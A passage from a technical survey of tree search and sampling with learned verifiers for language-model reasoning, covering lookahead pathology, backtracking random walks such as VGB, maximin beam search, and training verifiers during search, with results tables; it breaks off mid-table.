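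Yu and colleagues looked for the cause by having the proposer finish each discarded prefix several times, to see whether any attempt reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches that used the outcome-predicting networks, the search had discarded every viable prefix it had at some step. This happened most often when only a small share of the candidates were viable, which fits the example with a hundred rivals.

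The slow growth in coverage doesn't by itself show that more search gives worse answers, because repeated sampling may just improve faster. A second experiment by Yu and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They kept the number of finished solutions at eight and let the proposer write more candidates at each step. Coverage didn't improve, and in some settings it fell. The chance of keeping a viable prefix at the first step also sometimes fell as the number of candidates grew, even though more problems had a viable prefix available. Bell-curve noise alone wouldn't cause this fall with a steady proposer, so these verifiers probably overrated some kinds of wrong steps systematically.

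Coverage flatters repeated sampling wherever there is no exact verifier, because something still has to pick out the right answer among the 32.

Evidence from agents points the other way. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a language model scores several possible actions at each step and the agent takes the best. On tests of customer service and command-line work, success rose steadily as the number of candidate actions went from one to nine. Nine is few compared with the tables above, where systematic errors hurt results mainly after 25. A general language model may also have fewer blind spots as a judge than a small PRM trained on noisy labels.

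### An older puzzle from game trees

Game programmers met a similar problem around 1980. Chess programs of the time looked a few moves ahead, estimated the value of each resulting position, and passed the estimates back up the tree, taking the highest value on the program's own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. This procedure, *minimax*, gives perfect play if the values at the bottom of the tree are exact. Although the values were only estimates, programs that looked further ahead did play better, and people assumed that searching deeper would always help.

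Beal, Nau and Pearl found games in which looking further ahead led to worse moves, an effect that became known as *lookahead pathology*. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013, though the work is from the 1980s) explains the standard example, Pearl's board-splitting game. The game starts with a large square board filled at random with ones and zeros. One player cuts it into vertical strips and keeps one, the other cuts that strip horizontally and keeps one piece, and they alternate until a single square remains. The second player wins if that square holds a one.

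A natural way to estimate the second player's chances is to count the ones on the remaining board. Nau showed that this count is fairly accurate and gets more accurate as the board shrinks. A program that looks further ahead therefore uses better estimates, but on large enough boards it still plays worse. Taking a maximum tends to select an overestimate, and taking a minimum tends to select an underestimate, so each extra level adds more selection errors. Pearl calculated that the estimates must become over 50% more accurate with each level to offset these errors.

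Looking ahead does help in chess, and Nau and Pearl gave different explanations. Nau pointed out that the positions after two different moves are usually much alike, whereas in board splitting the pieces of the board are unrelated. Pearl's explanation was that a chess tree contains many early endings, where the program can determine the exact result.

Abramson tested Pearl's idea by adding a check to the count for some positions that are certain wins, such as a board with a full row of ones. Both players used the same rule, but one looked further ahead. The pathology disappeared in every setting where the plain count had produced it. This is encouraging for searches that combine a learned score with exact checks, as AlphaProof does.

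Later work by Nau and others identified three conditions that make the pathology worse: many options at each move, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and a score with few possible values. Researchers have also seen it in single-agent problems, which are closer to a search for a proof.

### When more simulations mislead

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, show that more search can make Monte Carlo tree search choose worse moves, even though it usually averages the values it finds below a move instead of taking the maximum. They built artificial games in which every position is a win for one side or the other. When the player to move can win, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability, called the *critical rate*.

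They prove that with a critical rate of 1, a search that explores widely enough makes worse decisions as it grows, even if it knows the exact value of every position it visits. Suppose there are two moves at each turn. Right after the good move, all the positions are wins, and right after the bad move, none are. One level further down, the shares of wins are 100% and 50%, then 50% and 25%, then 75% and 62.5%. The difference halves with every level, and most positions in a deep tree are near the bottom. The search averages over all of them, so it gradually loses the information it had at the start.

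The proof assumes a far stronger preference for exploration than anyone would choose in practice, but the effect also appeared in experiments without it. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each setting and gave the search between 10 and 100,000 rounds, with estimates modelled on those of the chess program Stockfish. At a critical rate of 1, extra rounds lowered decision quality in every setting. At 0.9 this happened mainly when there were many available moves and the search explored a lot, and at 0.5 it almost never happened.

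To see how much a wrong move matters in a real game, Nguyen and Ramanujan used Stockfish to count how many of the alternatives to the best move in a chess position would change which side was ahead. In about 40% to 50% of the positions, more than 90% of the alternatives did. That suggests a second-best move often loses, but the count includes every legal move, many of which no competent player would consider, and it treats a slight advantage as a win. Chess programs also get stronger with more search, and real chess positions have many features that the artificial games leave out. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether the pathology occurs in practice.

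A mathematical proof resembles the dangerous games in that a single wrong line usually ruins everything after it. If a search scores an early step by the average result of its continuations, a good step may score little better than a bad one, because nearly all continuations of both fail.

### A search whose claims held up

*Searching Beyond the Data* (Segan, Pysher and colleagues, 2026) found that a long search for hero picks in the video game Heroes of the Storm didn't end up with a candidate whose score was much too high, although the winner's curse suggests it would. Before each match, two teams take turns picking five heroes each from a pool of 90 and banning others. A network trained on 1.94 million of these drafts predicts the winner about 57% of the time, which is a lot for a game designed to be balanced. Monte Carlo tree search then looked for the picks the network rated highest.

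The search did choose hero combinations that were rare in its training data. In 63% of its teams, some group of three heroes had appeared together fewer than 25 times in the training games, compared with 5% of human teams. If the network were badly wrong about rare combinations, the search would have found those mistakes.

But on 260,539 later games, the network's predictions were no less accurate for rare teams than for common ones. The tenth of human teams whose heroes the network rated as working best together showed a winner's curse. They won about 1.4 percentage points less often than predicted, and this was equally true of rare and common teams.

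Hardly anybody has played the teams that the search picks, so real games can't be used to measure how good those teams are. Segan and colleagues therefore built simulated worlds that matched the real data, where they knew the true strength of every possible team. When they gave the search the true values in place of the network's, its teams' chance of winning rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 3.6), so the network's errors had made the search miss some good picks.

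They then trained a new network inside a simulated world and searched with it. Its predictions for the chosen teams were 0.6 points below the truth on average, with an interval from 1.8 below to 0.2 above. The search had missed some better teams, but the predictions for the teams it chose weren't systematically too high. Errors in a learned score can therefore make a search miss better answers without inflating the final score, and a developer who checks only for inflated scores wouldn't notice.

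Keeping the search close to familiar data, a common precaution, gave worse results. Banning rare groups of three lowered the results by 2.2 to 2.7 points in most of the simulated worlds, because it removed good teams along with bad ones.

Several features of the game help explain the mild result. A draft has only 16 picks and bans, and the search always played it out to the end before scoring it with the network, so it never relied on a score for an unfinished team. Its choices were also less extreme than they look. Most of the rare groups had appeared between 10 and 24 times, and only one team in 17,200 contained a group that was absent from the network's training data. One weakness of the simulated worlds is that they were overconfident about the kinds of team the search prefers.

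The network also had to be trained properly. Another version was overconfident because the statistics it learned from included the results of the games it was learning to predict. Searching against that version found teams that the network scored higher but independent models rated lower.

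## Can a search method tolerate an imperfect verifier?

A search can tolerate many of its verifier's errors if it can undo steps it has already accepted, or if it doesn't rely entirely on the highest score. The best-understood method is random backtracking, which Rohatgi and colleagues prove can stop small errors from building up over a long answer. Three methods from 2026 have less theoretical support but do well on reasoning problems.

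### Small errors in a long answer

When answers are either right or wrong, the *value* of a prefix is the proposer's chance of success from there, as before. For other rewards, Rohatgi and colleagues define it as the average reward of the answers the proposer produces from that prefix. If the values are exact, a search gets the proportions right by choosing each step with probability proportional to the proposer's probability for that step times the value of the new prefix.

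Learned values are estimates, and small errors in them can ruin this step-by-step sampling, as two examples show. In the first, the proposer writes random strings of A, B and C, and a string is correct if it contains no C. The search should produce every correct string equally often. Suppose the verifier's values are exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in A by 10%. The search then picks A 52.4% of the time instead of 50%.

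| Length of string | Correct average number of As | Actual average | Probability in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 98% |

The last column gives the share of probability that would have to move to turn the actual distribution into the correct one. Every string the search returns is still right, but at length 10,000 the search almost never returns a typical one.

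In the second example, the verifier is one step late. The proposer writes zeros and ones at random, and the reward is the share of ones. In the target distribution, about 73% of the digits are ones. The verifier gives each prefix the value of the prefix without its latest digit. These estimates are never wrong by more than a factor of two, but they are the same whether the latest digit is 0 or 1, so the search gets no guidance and writes 50% ones, however long the string is. The next estimate does show whether that digit was a good choice, but a search that only moves forward can't go back and change it.

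The verifier's errors cause harm because its value estimates are inconsistent with each other. The exact value of a prefix is the average of the values of its continuations. If the estimates also have this property, they are the exact values for a slightly different reward, and Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the error then doesn't grow with length. Training a network by ordinary regression doesn't ensure that its estimates have this property.

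### A random walk that can go back

Their algorithm, VGB, moves around the tree of prefixes and may go up as well as down. At each prefix it gives every possible move a weight:

- Going back one step has a weight equal to the estimated value of the current prefix.
- Going forward to a continuation has a weight equal to the proposer's probability for that step multiplied by the estimated value of the longer prefix.

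VGB then picks a move at random in proportion to these weights. (In the version for the proofs, it also stays where it is half the time, a standard device that makes such a walk settle down.)

Suppose the verifier gives a dead end a value of 0.3 but gives each of its continuations only 0.01. The walk goes back with probability 0.3/0.31, or about 97%. The walk doesn't need a threshold for rejecting a prefix or a rule for how many steps to erase. If the verifier detects a mistake only several steps later, the walk can keep going back until it finds a prefix with better continuations.

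When the estimates are exact, the forward weights add up to the value of the current prefix, so VGB still goes back half the time. This makes it slow, because a walk that goes up and down equally often needs about D² moves to travel D levels.

In return, errors at unfinished prefixes cancel out. Suppose a problem has two possible first steps, X and Y, each followed by two possible second steps. The proposer chooses evenly, and all four finished answers are right, so each should come up a quarter of the time. The verifier gives every prefix and answer a value of 1, except X, which it overrates at 2. Step-by-step sampling then chooses X two times out of three instead of half the time.

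VGB also enters X twice as often as Y. But it goes back from X two times out of three, and from Y only one time out of two. Each time it enters X from the start, it therefore averages 0.5 visits to finished answers before returning to the start, compared with one visit for Y. The two differences cancel, so in the long run VGB visits all four answers equally often.

In VGB, the estimated value of an unfinished prefix sets both the weight for entering it and the weight for going back, so overrating a prefix makes the walk spend too much time there but doesn't change the proportions among the finished answers. Those proportions depend only on the proposer's probabilities and the final rewards, which is why VGB needs an exact check at the end.

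The idea comes from a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. They wanted to draw random solutions to problems such as SAT using only rough counts of how many solutions start with each prefix. Earlier methods amplified the errors in those counts. If the proposer flips fair coins, the value of a prefix is the number of solutions that start with it divided by the number of possible completions, so a rough value gives a rough count. VGB extends the walk to language models, whose choices aren't equally likely, and to rewards that can fall between right and wrong.

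### What the guarantee requires

The main theorem assumes that every estimated value is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value and that the final reward is exact. After about D² × (1 + ε)^4 moves, up to logarithmic factors, the distribution of finished answers is almost exactly right. However, the walk may stop at an unfinished prefix. It stops at a finished answer with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)D), so it may have to be run on the order of D times, for a total of roughly D³ moves.

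At a depth of 100, D³ is a million, before constants and the factor for ε, while sampling whole answers can take on the order of 2^100 attempts. Larger errors in the estimates make VGB slower but no less accurate. If the estimates can be wrong by a factor of 2, the bound on the number of moves grows 16-fold, and if they can be wrong by a factor of 10, it grows 10,000-fold. Making the walk stay longer at finished answers would reduce D³ to D², and Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that methods of this kind can't do much better.

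When answers are either right or wrong, the verifier in this theorem may misjudge how promising a viable prefix is, but it has to recognize every dead end. The true value of a dead end is 0, and the only estimate within any factor of 0 is 0.

A second theorem requires the errors to be bounded only on average, over the prefixes of answers from the target distribution, and doesn't require an exact final reward. Its guarantee is weaker, because VGB may produce typical right answers less often than it should, by a factor proportional to D, and the bound on the number of moves grows as D^5. Running best-of-N on a number of VGB's answers proportional to D can make up for the shortfall, if the answers can be scored exactly. Growth of D^5 is still far better than exponential growth, but a method that needed that many moves would be impractical for a 1,000-step proof, where D^5 is 10^15.

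Some conditions that seem more natural provably aren't enough:

- *A small average error on the proposer's own output.* Suppose right answers begin with 50 zeros, which a coin-flipping proposer writes about once in 10^15 attempts. The verifier can be useless after those 50 zeros and still have a tiny average error, because the proposer almost never gets there.
- *A small absolute error.* If only one string of 100 digits is right, the true value of every prefix in the first half is below 10^-14. A verifier that gives them all 0 is almost perfectly accurate in absolute terms, but the search has to find the first 50 digits without help.
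- *A small mean squared error in the logarithm of the value.* This fails even if the average covers both the proposer's output and the target distribution. For problems with a single step, a different algorithm can make do with it, so the difficulty comes from having many steps.

These results matter because regression usually gives guarantees of the first two kinds. Rohatgi and colleagues do not settle when standard training meets their conditions, but they suggest a partial fix for absolute errors. If the errors are small compared with the proposer's chance of success from the start, adding a small constant to every estimate satisfies the conditions of the weaker theorem. The constant keeps the verifier from scoring a viable prefix 0, which fits the earlier finding that wrong rejections do the most harm during a search.

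### Finding one solution or sampling them fairly

A prefix oracle is enough to find one solution but not to sample solutions in fair proportions, as the three-bit example showed. Botta and colleagues generalize the example to strings of D random bits in which at least one bit must be 0. They prove that step-by-step rejection returns the string of D − 1 ones followed by a zero twice as often as any other valid string.

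Doubling the frequency of one string hardly matters, but step-by-step rejection can distort frequencies much more. Suppose a string of 11 bits is right if it begins with 1 or is all zeros, which gives 1,025 right strings. A prefix oracle accepts either first bit, and after a 0 it accepts only more zeros. Step-by-step rejection therefore returns the all-zeros string half the time instead of once in 1,025.

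Sampling in proportion to reward can also help a search find a good answer. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a case where beam search fails even with exact values, because each value measures the average reward from a prefix rather than the best reward reachable from it. Suppose a proposer generates strings of 20 bits by flipping fair coins. A string that begins with 1 always gets a reward of 1/512. A string that begins with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its last ten bits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. The average reward is therefore twice as high for strings that begin with 1. A beam of up to 512 prefixes drops every string that begins with 0 before reaching the last ten bits, and ends up with a reward of 1/512. Sampling in proportion to reward returns a string with a reward of 1 about a third of the time.

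### Backtracking in experiments

One experiment with VGB measured how long it took to find a single right answer. Rohatgi and colleagues had a proposer write blocks of four or five bits. It chose every bit in a block at random except the last, which was 1 if the number of ones before it was odd and 0 otherwise. A string was right if every block ended in 0. The value networks learned fairly quickly that a block ending in 1 made the string wrong, but took much longer to learn to detect the problem one bit earlier.

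Step-by-step sampling therefore had to guess a bit in each block, and with ten blocks all the guesses are right about once in 1,024 attempts. VGB could step back and try a different bit. Once the networks had learned to read the recorded bits, VGB needed less running time than step-by-step sampling, and its advantage grew with length. The networks gave dead ends positive values, which violates the theorems' assumptions. Backtracking can therefore help even when the guarantees don't apply.

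The other experiments mostly measured the distribution of outputs. On the A, B and C strings, with trained values and lengths from 5 to 10, VGB came closer to the correct distribution, especially for longer strings. When a small model had to complete strings of matched brackets, no setting of either of two standard methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety with a similar number of queries. When a Qwen model with half a billion parameters generated Python test cases, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better but did about equally well on two other measures.

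VGB usually needed more computation for these gains, and the longest strings in the bit-block task had only 50 bits. In the experiments, the walk stopped at the first finished answer, which the theorems don't cover. In the example with X and Y, stopping there returns an answer under X 57% of the time, compared with 67% for step-by-step sampling and the correct 50%, so some of the verifier's error remains.

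Botta and colleagues tested their simpler kind of backtracking with a trained verifier. This method replaces erased tokens with the model's most likely ones. For bracket strings, the verifier was a single layer that took the language model's activations as input and was trained on only 792 examples. From deliberately difficult prefixes, where the model had previously gone wrong, it completed 33% of the strings correctly without backtracking and 92% with up to four erasures of six tokens each. On 10,000 new prompts of an unusual kind, backtracking reduced errors from 462 to 200 with ordinary sampling, and from 240 to 179 when sampling already avoided unlikely tokens.

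They also asked CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write test cases for a simple Python function. The table shows the share of the 800 requested test cases that were both correct and distinct.

| Method | Correct and distinct |
|---|---|
| No verifier | 66.0% |
| Backtracking, random verdicts | 66.3% |
| Backtracking, trained verifier | 71.4% |
| Backtracking, exact verifier | 71.9% |
| Best of 2 candidates for each line | 68.4% |
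| Best of 8 candidates for each line | 55.9% |

The trained verifier did almost as well as the exact one, so most of the remaining failures came from the proposer. Raising the limit from 4 to 10 erasures didn't help with either verifier. Choosing the best of eight candidates for each line did worse than using no verifier, though part of that drop may come from repeated test cases, which this measure doesn't count.

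The verifier worked best when it rejected only prefixes to which it gave less than a 10% chance of being correct. Raising the cutoff to 50% lowered the share from 71.4% to 67.6%. The search could backtrack only four times in an answer of up to 384 tokens, so rejecting a correct prefix wasted one of its few attempts.

### Keeping prefixes that differ

To keep a beam from filling up with versions of the same bad idea, Joo and Klabjan choose the set of prefixes with the best worst case, which they call *maximin* search. They assume that similar prefixes have similar scoring errors. If the error has size at most B, in a sense that also limits how abruptly it can change between similar prefixes, the largest possible total error for a set is

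B × √(sum of K_ij over all pairs i, j in the set).

K_ij is the similarity between prefixes i and j, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The sum includes each prefix paired with itself. The search keeps the set with the highest total score after subtracting this error.

For example, let B = 0.5 and suppose the search can keep two prefixes. The top two score 0.80 and 0.79, but one is a rewording of the other. A third, unrelated prefix scores 0.60. Together, the top two get 1.59 − 0.5 × √4 = 0.59, while the first and third get 1.40 − 0.5 × √2 = 0.69. Maximin search therefore keeps the first and third, whereas ordinary beam search would keep the top two.

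The method needs no further training, and choosing the set added just 0.27% to the running time with a budget of 16. Joo and Klabjan report that it came first in 14 of 16 combinations of proposer, problem set and budget, including four ties. They also report average relative gains of 17% to 35% over ordinary PRM-guided beam search, but the accuracies they list give average gains of only about 3% to 28%. Much of the average gain comes from two AIME sets with 30 problems each, where a rise in accuracy from 8.9% to 16.7% counts as a gain of 88%. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, maximin search gained 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points. It also beat best-of-N in all four comparisons there, while ordinary beam search did not beat best-of-N in all four.

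Maximin search never returns to a prefix it has discarded. It only makes it less likely that a single error removes every good one.

### Limiting the width of the tree

Ordinary tree search can backtrack, but it may use up its budget on the first few steps. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the number of prefixes at each depth to W. Once a level is full, the search may extend only prefixes at that level or deeper. It scores each of these by its average score so far plus a bonus if it has rarely been tried, then adds one step to the prefix with the highest total. A search of depth D writes at most W × D unfinished prefixes, plus the finished answers. With W = 20 and D = 50, the limit is 1,000 unfinished prefixes, however many options each step has.

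The limit also restricts backtracking. The search can't return to level 4 once level 5 is full, so it can't reach the solution if 20 wrong prefixes fill level 5 before the verifier detects that they are wrong. An optional rule partly fixes this. Whenever the search finishes an answer, it deletes every stored prefix that begins the same way, which makes room for different beginnings. A second optional rule stops the search once enough finished answers agree.

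The table shows each model's average accuracy on four sets of problems, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The target was up to 16 finished answers per problem. A separate PRM judged Llama 3.1 8B's steps, while Qwen3-14B judged its own.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 54.3% (15,000) | 38.8% (36,000) |
| Beam search | 56.9% (10,000) | 40.7% (48,000) |
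| Monte Carlo tree search | 56.1% (65,000) | 41.2% (115,000) |
| Width-limited search | 62.4% (21,000) | 45.7% (30,000) |

The width limit seems to have mainly saved computation, although Xu and colleagues credit it with most of the improvement. On Qwen3-14B, the limit alone reached 41.7% accuracy, only a point above beam search, but used less than half the tokens. Most of the extra accuracy came from adding the deletion rule, which reopens the early levels and raised accuracy to 44.9%.

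In 10 of 60 successful runs on AIME 2024, the search first reached a wrong final answer, then went back and found the right one.

### Accepting steps at random

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that accepts each proposed step with a probability based on its scores, rather than always choosing the top-scoring step. One verifier estimates the chance V that a step is correct, and another estimates the chance Q that the proposer will reach the right answer from there. The search accepts the step with probability (V × Q)^α, where α sets how strongly these estimates affect acceptance. If it rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of the five at random, strongly favouring those with high scores. It generates several solutions independently and takes a vote on their final answers.

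Using two verifiers helps the search reject steps that are correct but make no progress. Restating the problem may get V = 0.95 and Q = 0.3, while a useful first equation may get V = 0.9 and Q = 0.8. With α = 1, the search accepts the restatement 29% of the time and the equation 72% of the time.

The tests used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on five sets of questions in mathematics, science, common sense and logic.

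| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 47.9% | 600 |
| Vote among 25 | 56.2% | 14,800 |
| Vote among 25, weighted by V | 59.4% | 14,800 |
| Beam search using V | 46.0% | 19,800 |
| Beam search using Q, then a vote | 60.7% | 12,600 |
| Random acceptance, α = 1 | 59.5% | 10,100 |
| Random acceptance, α = 10 | 63.1% | 15,200 |

Beam search using V did worse than a single answer with no verifier, even though it generated over 30 times as many tokens. Apparently, the soundness of each step alone did not predict well which solution would succeed.

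The best results came from weighting the verifiers' scores heavily. With α = 10, a step with V × Q = 0.8 is about a thousand times as likely to be accepted as one with 0.4. The search nearly always prefers the higher-scoring of the two, so its choices at each step are less random than one would expect from its name. The five solutions also never compete with each other, which may be a more important difference from beam search. An overrated step can spoil one solution without displacing the other four.

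Fadeeva and colleagues prove that accepted steps follow the ideal distribution if the scores are exact, apart from a small error caused by the limit of five proposals. In practice the scores aren't exact, and the search reached that limit on about 46% of steps even at α = 1, so the proof is a reason to try the method rather than a guarantee that it will work.

### When the verifier gets worse

The researchers also tested each of the 2026 methods with a weaker or deliberately corrupted verifier.

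| Method | Change to the verifier | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin search | Random noise in the scores, 100 problems | Accuracy fell 1.4%, compared with 12.7% for ordinary beam search |
| Width-limited search | Llama's own judgments in place of the PRM | Average accuracy fell from 62.4% to 45.1%, still ahead of the other methods |
| Random acceptance | Random noise in both scores, 100 problems from each of three sets | Accuracy generally fell, but the method stayed fairly stable, especially on science questions |

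Both noise experiments used independent noise, which is a mild test because it leaves out the systematic errors that make extra search harmful. Maximin search is meant to protect against errors that similar prefixes share, so noise that affects each prefix separately doesn't test its main assumption.

In a different and more informative experiment, Fadeeva and colleagues used science questions to test verifiers that had been trained on mathematics problems. On these unfamiliar questions, beam search using V got worse once it kept more than about three prefixes, while random acceptance remained among the best methods at nearly every budget. They also report that guidance helped less on common-sense questions when they used a much smaller verifier.

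The most realistic of these tests replaced the PRM with Llama's own judgments, and every method scored lower. Best-of-N fell from 54.3% to 40.2%, barely above the 39.6% that Llama scored with a single answer and no verifier. Width-limited search still beat best-of-N by about five percentage points, down from eight with the PRM. But with Llama as the verifier, it scored nine points lower than best-of-N did with the PRM.

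## Can a learned verifier be made reliable enough for search?

Backtracking and more varied beams make a search less sensitive to its verifier's errors, but a worse verifier still lowered the accuracy of every method. The alternative is to improve the verifier, but a better score on a test set isn't enough, because the search changes which prefixes the verifier evaluates.

### Why a good test score can mislead

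A test set is a fixed collection of prefixes, usually from solutions gathered in advance. During a search, however, the verifier's own verdicts determine which prefixes it judges next. If it overrates circular arguments, the search extends them, and the verifier soon has to judge prefixes that are rare in its training data. This mismatch between training and use is called *distribution shift*.

Phua and colleagues found several times that a model did well on recorded searches but poorly in new ones. One model scored 99.1% on recorded searches but at most 2% when it ran the search itself. A verifier for graph colouring was precise on recorded searches but not during new ones, and retraining it on positions the search had reached largely fixed the problem.

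The same remedy failed on satisfiability problems. The recorded searches contained mostly shallow dead ends that were easy to recognise, while a new search ran into hard ones near the critical decisions. Training on more than ten times as much data of the same kind wasn't enough. Retraining on positions from the search made the verifier drift, and within a few rounds the search solved almost nothing.

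### Learning during the search

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves that training a verifier during the search can work under certain conditions. The verifier judges one step at a time, and an expert then supplies the right verdict. The paper counts wrong acceptances (*soundness mistakes*) separately from wrong rejections (*completeness mistakes*).

Suppose the verifier is choosing among 1,000 possible rules for what counts as a correct step, and one of them is right. If it follows the majority of the rules that fit the expert's verdicts so far, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most nine mistakes. But some of these mistakes may be accepting wrong steps. A verifier that must never accept a wrong step can accept a step only if it is correct under all the remaining rules, and it may reject correct steps up to 999 times.

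For example, suppose a forager knows that exactly one of 1,000 kinds of mushroom is poisonous. To be completely safe, the forager has to refuse each kind until an expert approves it. A forager who can survive one poisoning can eat everything and will make only one mistake. Other sets of 1,000 rules are less extreme, but by the bound in *Verify to Amplify*, allowing one wrong acceptance always reduces the worst-case number of mistakes from 999 to at most 44, and allowing two reduces it to at most 18.

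The proposer can be weak. Balcan and colleagues call it *α-good* for a problem if, after any correct prefix it has produced, its next step is correct with probability at least α. This α corresponds to the per-step chance p. With several proposers, only one has to meet the condition at each step, so one could supply the calculus steps in a proof and another the geometry steps.

The search builds a solution one step at a time, retrying each rejected step up to a limit. After (1/α) × ln(D/δ) rejections in a row, the system answers "I don't know", where δ is the small chance of failing through bad luck that we allow. With α = 10%, D = 50 and δ = 1%, it gives up after 86 rejections in a row.

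During training, the expert checks the verifier's verdicts, and the verifier learns from its first mistake on each problem. The procedure then runs a full search on fresh problems with every version of the verifier from training, and keeps one that makes few errors of both kinds. This last step would also give some protection against the drift that Phua and colleagues saw, because it rules out any version that makes too many errors on the fresh problems, even one from late in training.

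The theorem bounds how often the finished system fails. Let γ be the share of problems for which the proposer is α-good, and let ε_s and ε_c be the shares on which the verifier makes a wrong acceptance or a wrong rejection. With probability at least 1 − δ, training produces a system that returns a wrong solution on at most ε_s of problems and answers "I don't know" on at most

(1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ.

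Suppose the verifier makes at most 1 wrong acceptance and at most 49 wrong rejections while it learns, and the target for ε_s + ε_c is 5%. Under the theorem, the 5% splits in the same proportion, so ε_s is 0.1% and ε_c is 4.9%. If γ = 90% and δ = 1%, the system gives a wrong solution at most once in 1,000 problems and no solution at most 16% of the time. A proposer working alone that barely meets α = 10% would complete a 50-step solution once in 10^50 attempts. The first stage of training takes about 8,000 problems, and the expert may have to judge hundreds of steps for each one.

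Balcan and colleagues regard wrongly rejecting a step as less harmful than wrongly accepting one, because the proposer can try again after a rejection. The search in *Verify to Amplify* cannot backtrack and has no exact check at the end, so a wrongly accepted step stays in the answer. In the satisfiability experiments, wrong acceptances were the less harmful mistake, because those searches could backtrack and ended with an exact check.

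### What the guarantee depends on

The most important assumption is what the expert counts as "correct". If the expert approves every valid step, the theorem guarantees only a valid derivation, which may repeat steps and never reach an answer. Balcan and colleagues therefore say the result is most relevant when the expert also checks for progress. Every prefix the expert approves can then be completed, so the expert is a prefix oracle.

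Under the theorem, a prefix oracle is still needed, but only during training, which can make it practical. If each training problem comes with a complete list of its correct solutions, a program can label any prefix by checking whether a solution begins with it. For four queens the list is (2, 4, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 4, 2). Neither solution starts with 1, so the corner queen is wrong. The learned verifier then has to judge prefixes on new problems without a list.

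A learned verifier can be made reliable enough for search only if one of the rules it can represent is exactly right. This is the second major assumption. A verifier that can represent only conflict checks would keep accepting corner queens no matter how many labels it was trained on. For hard instances of knapsack, computing any exactly right rule would take as long as solving the problem.

The expert's labels also have to be free of errors. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics to mark the first error in solutions written by language models. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few of the experts agreed. The first three experts all agreed on only 48% of the flawed solutions kept from one olympiad-level set. Balcan and colleagues leave noisy labels as an open problem, along with backtracking and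 the running time of their algorithms.

They also prove that the verifier sometimes has to learn from its own searches. In their counterexample, the proposer behaves well until the verifier rejects a correct step. After that, the proposer suggests a particular wrong step half the time. Records of searches with a perfect verifier never show this behavior, because a perfect verifier never rejects a correct step. A verifier trained on m such records must either reject correct steps at a constant rate or accept wrong ones at a rate of order d/m, where d measures how complex the set of possible rules is. Training the verifier on its own searches reduces the rate at which it accepts wrong steps to about 1/m, up to logarithmic factors.

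The counterexample is artificial, but real proposers can also do worse after a wrong rejection. When GPT-4 criticised its own correct colourings, it usually replaced them with worse ones.

### Judging the path instead of the position

Recorded searches can also teach a verifier to rely on the wrong information. Whether a chess position is checkmate depends only on the position, not on the moves that led to it. Likewise, whether a search should backtrack depends on its current state. Phua and colleagues found that transformers, the type of network behind language models, often learn to base this decision on the path that led to the state instead.

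Small transformers were trained on 5,000 recorded searches. At each step, the model either chose a variable and its value or signaled a backtrack. A conventional program then worked out the consequences and recorded the resulting state, including any contradiction and the options already tried, so the current entry contained everything the model needed.

To test whether the model used only that entry, the researchers found 28,420 pairs of satisfiability searches that had reached the same state by different routes. The model preferred the same action in only 71% of the pairs. When they deleted the earlier decisions and showed the model just the problem and the current state, it solved 5% of the problems. A much simpler network that received only features of the current state solved 99%.

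Their remedy, *Selective State Attention*, is a mask that stops each entry from using earlier ones but still lets the model read the problem and the current state. With the mask, the model preferred the same action within each of the 28,420 pairs.

| Task | Solved without the mask | Solved with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability, earlier decisions deleted | 5% | 93% |
| Satisfiability, earlier decisions kept | 17% | 29% |
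| Graph colouring, 30 points | 70% | 98% |
| Graph colouring, 50 points | 0.2% | 96% |
| Blocksworld, 5 blocks | 9% | 51% |
| Blocksworld, 7 blocks | 5% | 16% |

The mask also gave perfect results on a fourth task, parsing ambiguous expressions. The low score in the second row has a different cause. The mask hides the contents of earlier entries but not their length, so a long record pushes the current entry to text positions the model never saw in training.

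Simpler remedies failed. Hiding half of the history at random during training, showing only the last three decisions, or removing the history left the model solving about 3% to 4% of the satisfiability problems once the earlier decisions were gone. Training directly on 100,000 separate states worked as well as the mask, so transformers can learn the rule, and the problem comes from training them on whole records.

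An ordinary accuracy test would have favoured the wrong model. With the full record available, the unmasked model gave states with a contradiction a higher backtracking score than states without one 94% of the time, and the masked model did so 90% of the time. Without the record, the unmasked model fell to 77%, while the masked model stayed at 90%.

The mask helps only with contradictions that the conventional program has already exposed. In a separate test, an exact program chose the variables and the masked model decided whether to backtrack. In graph colouring, the model's decisions on exposed contradictions were 99.5% accurate, but the search solved only 38.5% of the problems because the rest required the model to recognise dead ends earlier.

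Phua and colleagues suggest that a language model could get a similar benefit if a program replaced the model's context with only the current state at every step, but they haven't tested this. MAKER worked in much the same way on the Towers of Hanoi, though it didn't need to backtrack.

### Finer scores and repeated judgments

A general language model can also serve as the verifier without special training, but its scores are coarse. When asked to rate two attempts at a task from 1 to 5, it may give both a 5.

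*LLM-as-a-Verifier* describes a way to get more information from the same judgment. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. The method averages the scores using these probabilities as weights. If 5 has a probability of 60% and 4 has a probability of 40%, the result is 4.6 instead of 5.

In one example, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. In one attempt, the agent checked its new query against the original on the real database, and in another it did not. The researchers had the verifier compare the two attempts 100 times.

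| Scoring method | Right attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
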